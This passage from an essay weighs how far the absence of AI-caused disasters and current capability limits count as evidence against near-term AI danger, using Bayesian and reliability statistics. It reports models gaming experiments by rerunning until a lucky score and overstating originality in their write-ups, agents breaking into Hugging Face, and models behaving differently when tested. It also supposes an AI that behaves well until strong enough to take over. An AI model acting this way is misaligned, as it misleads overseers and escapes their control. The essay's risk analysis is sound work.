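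METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress may raise the probability of near-term danger by more than the absence of major disasters so far lowers it. A person can therefore accept that this absence is reassuring and still reasonably be more worried than a year ago.

### What "near" includes

"Dangerous AI is near" covers several hypotheses, some of which make disasters by now more likely than others do. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about Warren. There might have been no saboteurs, a few acting alone, or a disciplined organisation that was waiting. The absence of sabotage was evidence for the waiting organisation over the lone saboteurs, who would probably have done something by then. It was still evidence against there being any saboteurs, so Warren's argument fails. But the absence of an event can make one version of a hypothesis more likely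 even as it makes the hypothesis as a whole less likely.

Maria's 30 percent might be divided among three possibilities. She gives 6 percent to AI already being dangerous and poorly protected, in which case a disaster by now was very likely. She gives 9 percent to AI already being dangerous but held back by protections or by a lack of people trying to misuse it. She gives the remaining 15 percent to no present system being dangerous but a dangerous one arriving within a few years. With the chances of disaster in the table below, the average over the whole 30 percent is still 20 percent.

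| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of an agreed disaster by now | After the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already dangerous, poorly protected | 6% | 80% | 1.3% |
| Already dangerous, held back | 9% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Not dangerous yet, but soon | 15% | 2% | 15.9% |
| Not dangerous soon | 70% | 2% | 74.1% |

The absence of major AI-caused disasters so far nearly rules out the possibility that AI is already dangerous and poorly protected. It makes it slightly more probable that AI will become dangerous soon, but it raises the probability that AI won't in the same proportion, because a clean record up to now was equally likely in either case. The record of existing systems can't help us decide between these two possibilities unless it is also evidence about the systems that come next.

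This limits how strongly the absence of disasters can count against near-term danger. Half of Maria's 30 percent is on systems that are not dangerous yet. So even if AI that was already dangerous were certain to have caused a disaster, her chance of a disaster by now, assuming danger is near, would be only 51 percent. To reach 90 percent, she would have to put about nine-tenths of her probability for near-term danger on systems that are already dangerous. Hanania's examples of early cars and railways may support a high chance of harm from dangerous systems already in use, but they don't help predict whether the next generation of AI will be dangerous.

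A sceptic can try to get past the ceiling by counting missing precursors as well as missing disasters. If dangerous AI is still two years off, there may be little reason to expect a disaster today but good reason to expect hacking incidents or faster AI research. The absence of these precursors would then be much stronger evidence than the absence of disasters, but it is hard to argue that they are absent after the break-ins of 2026 and METR's report. Someone who believes the danger is near can also answer the sceptic by supposing that it gives no early signs, but that hypothesis then needs support from something other than the record so far.

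### Whether we would have heard

This all assumes that we would know about a disaster if one had happened. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the inference "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his conditions for relying on it. There must be a source that covers the subject reliably, and enough time must have passed for it to find and report the news. The source must have reported nothing, and the person drawing the inference must be someone a report would have reached.

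In a newspaper article, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut" and gives examples of when it works and when it fails. If you have not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But when Goldberg told a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend denied it, saying he would have heard. He was well informed, but his news sources had given the subject little attention. Silence about conditions in a local prison may also mean only that nobody is reporting on them.

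A major AI-caused disaster resembles both the tower and the prison examples. Everyone would hear about an event that killed many people or cost billions, but AI's part in it might stay hidden, as it did at first after the Binance theft. The lack of known disasters is evidence that none has happened only to the extent that we would have heard about both the event and AI's part in it. This inference is therefore less secure than the one about the Eiffel Tower, though more secure than an inference from silence about small AI harms.

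The more Maria was relying on the silence, the more hidden disasters affect her numbers. Suppose that AI's part would have stayed hidden in a quarter of the disasters it caused. With her first estimate, the final probability that dangerous AI is near rises only from 26 to 27 percent. If she had expected a disaster with 90 percent probability, the chance of one that people *recognised* would fall to about 68 percent, and her final answer would triple, from about 4 percent to 12. An argument from silence is strong only if reporting is nearly perfect, because silence must be very unlikely if the hypothesis is true.

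### When nobody agrees on the numbers

According to Sober, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false, and people who repeat it mean something weaker. Strevens offers a reading on which they mean something very close to what they say, namely that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Strevens defines objective evidence as evidence whose strength investigators can agree on. If they cannot agree how probable it was that no evidence would appear, each may have a personal reason to change their mind, but they have no basis for a shared conclusion.

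The difficulty is that a hypothesis rarely fixes the probability of an observation by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims about the circumstances. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the possible circumstances, and the hypothesis does not affect how likely each one is, then:

P(E | H) = P(E | H and a₁) × P(a₁) + P(E | H and a₂) × P(a₂) + ...

For fossils, the circumstances include where the animals lived, what ate them and where the expedition dug. Palaeontologists who disagree about these circumstances will also disagree about what finding no fossils means.

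People who disagree about how likely a search was to succeed can still agree on what a find would show. In the fossil example, suppose the chance of finding a fossil of a form that existed was 90 percent instead of 2 percent. A find still favours shared ancestry by ten to one, because the 90 percent appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out. If the search finds nothing, the chance doesn't cancel, and the ratio is 0.11 instead of 0.98. The same people can therefore disagree widely about how strongly a failed search counts against shared ancestry.

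The same asymmetry applies to AI. A thoroughly documented disaster would convince nearly everyone that some AI system is dangerous, whatever they had thought about the odds beforehand. What we can conclude from the absence of disasters so far depends on how many people have tried to do great harm with AI, how good the protections are and how long it takes to turn an ability into an attack, and people disagree about all of these. Strevens calls agreement on the direction of the evidence "worthless" without agreement on its degree, since we could not tell whether to conclude that the intermediate form never existed or that nobody had looked hard enough.

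That is too strong for the AI case. Strevens accepts that objectivity comes in degrees, and people who cannot agree on a number may agree on a range. Suppose everyone granted that, if dangerous AI were near, the chance of a disaster by now would have been between 10 and 50 percent. Someone who began 30 percent confident that it was near would then have to end up between about 18 and 28 percent. This range is wide, but it excludes both the view that the clean record changes nothing and the view that it has refuted the fears. Strevens also admits that the strict doctrine may go "a little too far", because it implies that no amount of fruitless searching counts as scientific evidence unless the search covers every possible place.

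Brewer suggests a more practical response, based on a dispute about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Certain rocks that seem to form only where one plate slides under another are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern concludes that plates did not move in the modern way for much of that time. Others reply that the rocks formed and later eroded, or that a hotter Earth did not produce them. Stern answers that erosion would have affected the different kinds of rock differently, but their frequencies rise and fall together. Brewer thinks geologists are right to take the absence seriously, even when the chance of finding the rocks was never high, because doing so makes them test assumptions like these.

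Brewer's argument is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't turn weak evidence into strong evidence. It does show how to better estimate the number that matters. Researchers can test whether protections stop determined attackers, and investigators can find out whether the criminals they catch tried to use AI and what stopped them. The clean record is strong evidence against danger from existing models if many people have tried to cause a disaster with them and failed because the models were no help, but weak evidence if hardly anyone has tried. Without such findings, the clean record makes near-term danger somewhat less likely, and a sceptic who wants it to count for more has to argue that a disaster would probably have happened by now if dangerous AI were near.

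## How much safety a clean record can show

The chance that dangerous AI would have caused a disaster by now depends on how often it would cause one. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Maria's first estimate, a 20 percent chance, amounts to about one disaster every 18 years, and her 90 percent estimate to one every 21 months. Figures like these are hard to defend directly, so engineers who assess safety equipment often work backwards from a period without failures to find which failure rates are too high to fit it.

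### The rule of three

The simplest calculation assumes that disasters happen independently and at a constant hazard rate, meaning that the expected number per year stays the same. If the rate is λ disasters a year, the chance of none in T years is:

P(no disaster in T years) = e^(−λT)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this chance falls to 5 percent when λT = 3, or λ = 3/T. For four years, that is 0.75 disasters a year. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would have been below 5 percent, so 0.75 is the 95 percent upper bound.

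Under medicine's rule of three, if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues described the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and wanted surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 3 percent. Similarly, after the 24 space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, no one could rule out a failure rate of nearly 12 percent.

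The medical formula approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the risk per patient and n is the number of patients. The approximation works only for small risks, so it fails when four years are treated as four patients. Solving the equation exactly for n = 4 gives a 53 percent chance of disaster per year, the same as the chance of at least one disaster in a year when the rate is 0.75.

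An upper bound is not an estimate. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drugs, the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it really is. The record fits many lower rates much better than it fits 0.75:

| True rate of disasters | Chance of a clean record over four years |
|---|---|
| One a century | 96% |
| One a decade | 67% |
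| One every four years | 37% |
| One every two years | 14% |
| Two a year | 0.03% |

Anyone who expected several major disasters a year from 2022 onwards was wrong. But the record is only weak evidence that the rate is one a century rather than one a decade, because four years without a disaster are about 0.7 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A technology that caused a disaster killing thousands of people once a decade would be very dangerous, yet its first four years would probably pass without one.

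All this assumes the record is clean. If the Binance theft counts as a major AI-caused disaster, the upper bound rises from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of three gives a ceiling, but people usually want to know the chance of a disaster next year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such questions in the 18th century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

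(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no disasters in four years, this is 1 in 6.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with billiard balls. One ball rolls along a table, and its distance from the left edge stands for the unknown yearly chance of disaster. Another ball then rolls for each year, and any that stops to the left of the first counts as a disaster. After four clean years, there are five balls on the table, with the first one furthest left. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the six gaps around them, counting the two at the ends. Only one gap lies to the left of the first ball, so the chance of a disaster in the fifth year is 1 in 6.

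One problem with the formula is that its answer depends on the unit of time, as *Survival Times and Probabilities* shows. The chance of a disaster in the next four years is 1 in 3 if the past four count as a single trial, but almost 1 in 2 if they are counted in days. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest a correction that gives the same answer in any unit. After T years without a disaster, the chance of one in the next y years is y / (T + y). For AI, with T = 4, that is 1 in 5 for the next year and 5 in 9 for the next five.

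Those numbers are high for a record without a single disaster, mostly because Laplace's rule assumes ignorance. Before any trials, it gives every event a 50 percent chance. On the day ChatGPT came out, it would have given a 50 percent chance that AI would cause a major disaster within a year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that, for this reason, the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

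Arbital makes a related complaint about Laplace's own example, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It argues that even someone who knew no astronomy should have given extra weight to the possibility that the sun *always* rises. A sceptic could likewise give a 50 percent chance to the hypothesis that AI of the present kind cannot cause a major disaster, and use Laplace's assumption for the other 50 percent. Four clean years were only 20 percent likely under Laplace's assumption, so the clean record raises the sceptic's confidence that such AI cannot cause a major disaster from 50 to 83 percent. The chance of a disaster next year is then 1 in 36, which is one sixth of what Laplace's assumption alone gives from the same evidence.

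### Counting conversations instead of years

Four years is a short record, and the many billions of conversations people have had with AI systems in that time don't necessarily make it stronger evidence of safety.

Suppose there were 100 billion conversations a year, or 400 billion in all, and none caused a major disaster. The rule of three then puts the risk per conversation below 3 in 400 billion. Over another 100 billion conversations next year, the upper bound on the expected number of disasters is 0.75. This bound would be the same with a thousand conversations a year or a trillion, because the number of conversations cancels out. If use grows, counting conversations weakens the sceptic's case. With 400 billion conversations next year, the upper bound would be three disasters.

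Most of these conversations also could not have caused a disaster, since they were about recipes, homework and office work. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, faced this problem when designing a test for software that estimates shoppers' ages. To pass, the software must catch every under-age customer in a set of samples. If it catches all of them in a set of 60, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent. The test included only customers aged 12 to 17. The software would almost certainly recognise a four-year-old as a child, so including small children would have improved its score without showing whether it could recognise a 17-year-old as under-age.

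The equivalent of the 17-year-old is a serious attempt to do great harm with AI, or an AI agent with enough access to do it by accident. Nobody knows how many of these there have been. The same objection applies to counting from 1956, when research under the name "artificial intelligence" began. Seventy years without a disaster would lower the upper bound to about 0.04 disasters a year, but for most of that time no AI system could hold a conversation, let alone help anyone make a weapon.

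### How safety engineers treat zero failures

Self-driving cars are an easier case, because engineers know what they are counting and can compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

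That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a death rate 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before the cars went on sale could never settle, by itself, whether they were safe.

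In a reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, and driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars driven an ordinary amount would cover in a year. The suggestion is sensible for cars because we know roughly what share of crashes are fatal, but we don't know what share of AI break-ins or leaks would grow into a disaster.

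Even the figure of 275 million miles assumes that each mile is an independent test, which engineers often doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is unsure of this assumption. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, rather than inventing a complete set of starting probabilities. Many sets of starting probabilities fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the tests.

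Salako and Zhao use the example of a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If test results are independent, as is usually assumed, about 46,000 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the system meets the target. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that successes cluster. As tests without a failure accumulate, this assessor's confidence at first rises almost as fast as in the usual calculation, but then it slows, peaks and falls towards zero.

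After enough successes, a bad test explains the record better than a sound test of an imperfect system does. Even a system that meets the target sometimes fails. If it fails once in 20,000 demands, its chance of passing 200,000 independent tests in a row is less than 1 in 20,000. But a bad system can pass any number of tests if all of them are easy, or if the people running them cannot recognise a failure.

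In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, the effect is much weaker if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults. A sceptic who believes that present AI cannot cause a disaster is in that position and can keep gaining confidence from each clean year, but much of that confidence comes from the belief the sceptic started with.

We have strong reasons to expect AI failures to cluster. Everyone who talks to a given model relies on the same parameters and protections, so a trick that gets round those protections in one conversation will often work in thousands of others. A billion conversations before anyone finds the trick are closer to one long test than to a billion independent ones. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the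 results.

A few failures can even be more reassuring than none. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which an assessor should have less confidence in a system after a perfect run than after a run with some failures. Isolated failures suggest that the tests were hard enough to cause problems and that someone was able to notice them. Similarly, when a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. For AI, we know how many years the record covers, but not how many serious attempts to cause a disaster it includes.

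### Rising and falling hazards

The calculations so far assume a constant hazard rate, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Since 2022, AI systems have become more capable and more widely used, and the protections have grown too. One commenter in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects to using the rule for AI because improving technology makes new achievements more likely each year.

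Suppose the hazard doubles every year. If the first year carried one unit of exposure to disaster, the past four carried 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the next year will carry 16. By the rule of three, the hazard is at most 3/15, or 0.2 disasters per unit, which allows up to 3.2 disasters next year. After a fifth clean year, the past would carry 31 units and the next year 32, so the upper bound would still be above three. As long as the doubling continued, each new year would carry more exposure than all the previous years together, and the bound would stay above three however long the clean record.

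If the hazard instead halves every year, the past four years again total 15 units of exposure (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), and next year adds half a unit. The upper bound for next year is then 0.1 disasters. The table also shows results from Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with units of exposure in place of years.

| Yearly change in the hazard | Upper bound on disasters next year | Chance of a disaster next year (Sevilla and Erdil) |
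|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.1 | 3% |
| Stays the same | 0.75 | 20% |
| Rises by half | 1.9 | 38% |
| Doubles | 3.2 | 52% |

The first and last rows both add up to 15 units of hazard over the past four years, so a clean record is equally likely under either, even though their hazards for next year differ by a factor of 32. Determining whether the hazard is rising or falling therefore requires evidence other than four years without a disaster.

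Aviation is the best-known example of a hazard that has fallen over time. The rate of fatal accidents per flight on commercial jets is less than a tenth of what it was in the 1960s. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, manufacturers correct the fault in every aircraft of the type, and pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Judging flying today by an airline's record from the 1970s would make it look much more dangerous than it is.

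AI developers can learn in a similar way, and in some respects faster. Millions of people try to make a new model misbehave within days of its release, and a developer can correct a fault for every user at once. If Krishnan is right that engineers make technology safe as they build it, the hazard may fall even as systems become more capable.

People who survive a run of dangerous years should usually conclude that those years were less dangerous than they feared, not that a disaster is overdue. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* compares the hypothesis that a high-risk year has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe with the hypothesis that the chance is 5 percent. Four such years without a catastrophe are about 13 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, and twenty are about 375,000 times as likely.

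But the comparison with aviation has weak points. Airlines learned much of what they know about safety from disasters, and AI developers have had none to learn from. An aircraft type also remains in service for decades, so a correction stays useful, while a new AI model may replace the old one within months and have abilities whose failures nobody has seen. Salako and Zhao describe a family of statistical models in which software becomes more reliable with every repair, provided the repairs add no new faults. Their own method does not cover updates that remove faults or accidentally add them, and frontier developers release such updates all the time.

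To find out which case AI is in, one would have to measure the parts of the hazard separately:

hazard = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Here an "attempt" includes an agent's accidental opportunity to do great harm. Police and developers could count the deliberate attempts they discover, as long as they looked equally hard each year. To measure an attempt's chance of success, the same outside team could try to break each new model's protections with the same effort. If breaking one model takes ten hours and breaking its successor takes a hundred, the hazard is probably falling, unless the successor can do much more damage once broken. If old tricks keep working on newer, more capable models, the hazard is probably rising. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is about ability, so it makes a rising hazard more plausible but does not show how well the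 protections have kept up.

### Russell's chicken

In 1912 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken that had learned to expect food from the same man every day. One day the man wrung its neck instead. After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule would have given the chicken a 1 in 102 chance of not being fed the next day. That estimate would have fallen with each feeding, so it would have been at its lowest on the day the man killed the chicken.

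Inferring the future from the past assumes that whatever produced the past will keep working in the same way. This assumption failed for the chicken because the food was part of a plan to eat it. To discover the plan, the chicken needed to know something about farming, such as what had happened to older chickens, because counting more carefully would not have revealed it.

The story shows that people cannot use a record to choose between two explanations that both predict it. A farmer who keeps chickens as pets and a farmer who fattens them both bring food every day, so each meal has a likelihood ratio of 1. The story does not show that induction is worthless, since the chicken was right on 100 mornings out of 101, and most of what people know about safe food and reliable machines comes from the same kind of reasoning. It also gives no reason to think that AI is like the farmer.

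### Probabilities that evidence cannot settle

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that we are in the chicken's position with AI. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same number from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact. Astronomers agree on how orbits work, and each new observation of an asteroid brings their estimates closer together.

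There is no such agreement about how AI would cause a catastrophe, or whether it would. The essay contrasts two ways of thinking about superintelligence. One, loosely based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The other, loosely based on Yudkowsky, compares it to an approaching asteroid. Each framework makes some futures simpler to describe than others, and people tend to give simpler theories a higher starting probability, so the two sides start out with different estimates. Normally, evidence would gradually narrow the gap. But if both frameworks predict that nothing terrible happens until very late, another clean year fits them equally well, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. The author calls this "evidential screening" and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not bring the two sides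 together.

Other evidence may not help either, because the two sides can read it in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control of it, while the other may conclude that the warning will lead governments to act in time. Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar complaint about giving a single number for the chance of doom. Researchers can measure how often present methods of controlling AI fail, but turning those measurements into a "15% chance of extinction" takes a series of judgements about things that have never happened.

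The argument works well against some uses of the clean record. If an AI system would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to take over, years of good behaviour are almost no evidence about whether it will do so. But the ratio is 1 only for theories that predict the same history, and many fears about AI don't fit the history we have had. Someone who thought in 2022 that criminals would soon use chatbots to kill thousands of people expected something that hasn't happened. A thousand years without a catastrophe would also refute any theory that one was likely within a decade.

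Where the record doesn't settle the question, the essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what they would conclude from it. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of computing power illegally and without human direction. If both sides agreed that this would make catastrophe more likely, then by conservation of expected evidence both should become a little less worried each year it did not happen. El Louadi and Sacks also argued from missing precursors, but they chose the precursors without the agreement of the people they were criticising.

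## What today's limitations show

Tests of what AI systems can do give results within weeks and let researchers see how a system fails. If the two sides instead agreed to watch for an event, such as an AI system illegally acquiring computing power, they might have to wait years for it. Sceptics who argue from present limitations therefore have better evidence than those who argue from the absence of disasters so far, at least about the systems tested. It is harder for them to draw conclusions about the systems that companies will build over the next five years.

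### What the systems failed at

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether two models from mid-2026 could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch corrected for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with a method that did not improve performance at all.

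Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, but they still fell short of it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper, which suggests that the models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. However, the test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another.

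Other tests of long, open-ended work support the same conclusion. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded the results as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they kept pursuing ideas that had already failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) describes a trial of those two new models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

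The best experiment on biological weapons used older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques or given a protocol. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use that summer's frontier models, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

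So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. A nonsignificant result was therefore 64 percent likely if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent likely if AI had no effect. Taken alone, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, which is weak evidence against a doubling. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28, which is stronger evidence against an effect of that size.

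Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but it does not show that the models were useless to novices.

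Current models also still make things up. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent. These rates exclude the questions a model answered correctly, so a model that answers 70 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers. Eighteen wrong answers that look like the right ones would be a serious obstacle for someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment. But frequent guessing is not a fixed limit of the technology, since one model guessed on only 4 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

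### How quickly limits fall

In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The low scores in March did not mean that such reasoning was years away.

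The length of tasks that models can complete has been growing for longer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives METR's estimates in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). These estimates use a 50 percent success rate, not the 80 percent that Naam used.

| Year | Model | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
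| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

This is between ten and eleven doublings in about four years, or one every four or five months. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are much lower, but agents are also succeeding more often at real research work. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October.

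The biology trial is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. This suggests that bad advice contributed to the novices' failures, which many people had blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. The 2026 models give more accurate advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of assembling them, while a 2026 model got both right.

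Rising test scores somewhat exaggerate progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. A perfect score may therefore mean less than people expected when the test was new. But forecasters have had a chance to allow for this, and they have still mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, expected models to score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but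 they reached 94 percent by September.

When progress is fast, a failure today is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do years from now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to do research unaided will arrive in 2030. Models tested in October 2026 might still have a 95 percent chance of failing Epoch's test. If such AI will not arrive until 2045, that chance might be 99 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96, so a failure hardly helps us choose between 2030 and 2045. It is much better evidence about the next few months. If such AI were due by the end of 2026, the chance of failure in October might be only 20 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 when compared with arrival in 2045.

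A sceptic making claims about the next five years needs an argument about the rate of progress. Naam gives one in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimating that the process by which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a better argument against runaway self-improvement than any list of present failures, because it would still apply after models had learned to do the tasks on the list. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same.

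### Uneven abilities

Performance on a few tasks is a poor guide to an AI's other abilities. It is a better guide for people, since someone who can do advanced research can usually also keep a simple project on track. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. GPT-5.6 Sol did very poorly at inventing a training method, yet OpenAI called it "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability", though below the company's highest risk level (Zvi, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be good at research to do it.

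Uneven abilities can also protect us. OpenAI notes that severe harm usually requires a chain of successful steps. If an attack has five steps and a system succeeds at each one half the time, it completes all five only about 3 percent of the time. A system that excels at four of the steps but can't do the fifth can't complete the attack on its own.

One way around an AI system's weaknesses is for a person to do the steps it can't, as researchers already do. Uneven abilities are therefore better protection against misaligned systems than against misuse. Fable 5 failed at research when it worked alone, but it sped up people's work in a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in the full eight with the older Opus 4.6.

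The second way is to keep trying. An agent with a 5 percent chance of breaking into a computer has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. Sixty attempts may take an afternoon, and the agent learns at once whether each has worked. A laboratory attempt can take weeks, and a novice may not be able to tell why it failed. Unreliability therefore protects much better against biological attacks than against digital ones.

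### What a failed test measures

A test score depends on the people, instructions and tools around a model as well as on the model itself. The same model scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100 percent with another.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, gives a clearer example. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it. Novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices scored only about half as high as the models, perhaps because they overruled correct answers or asked the wrong questions. Anyone who judged the models by the novices' scores would have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

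The same may have happened in the biology trial. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded an image to a model, although much laboratory work depends on judging how something looks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A determined attacker might practise for months, or use software that connects a model to laboratory tools. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more effort of the same kind might not have helped.

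*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents could choose the next experiment when given the records of real laboratory projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. A one-sentence hint was sometimes enough to correct the agents, which showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. An expert user could supply such hints, but a novice would not know what to say.

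Some failures reflect a real lack of ability rather than a flaw in the test. Fable 5 could not match SDPO even when given the paper, which was a very large hint. The harder testers have tried to get a model to succeed, the more strongly its failure suggests inability. Testers must also consider that some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

### Unreliable systems with access

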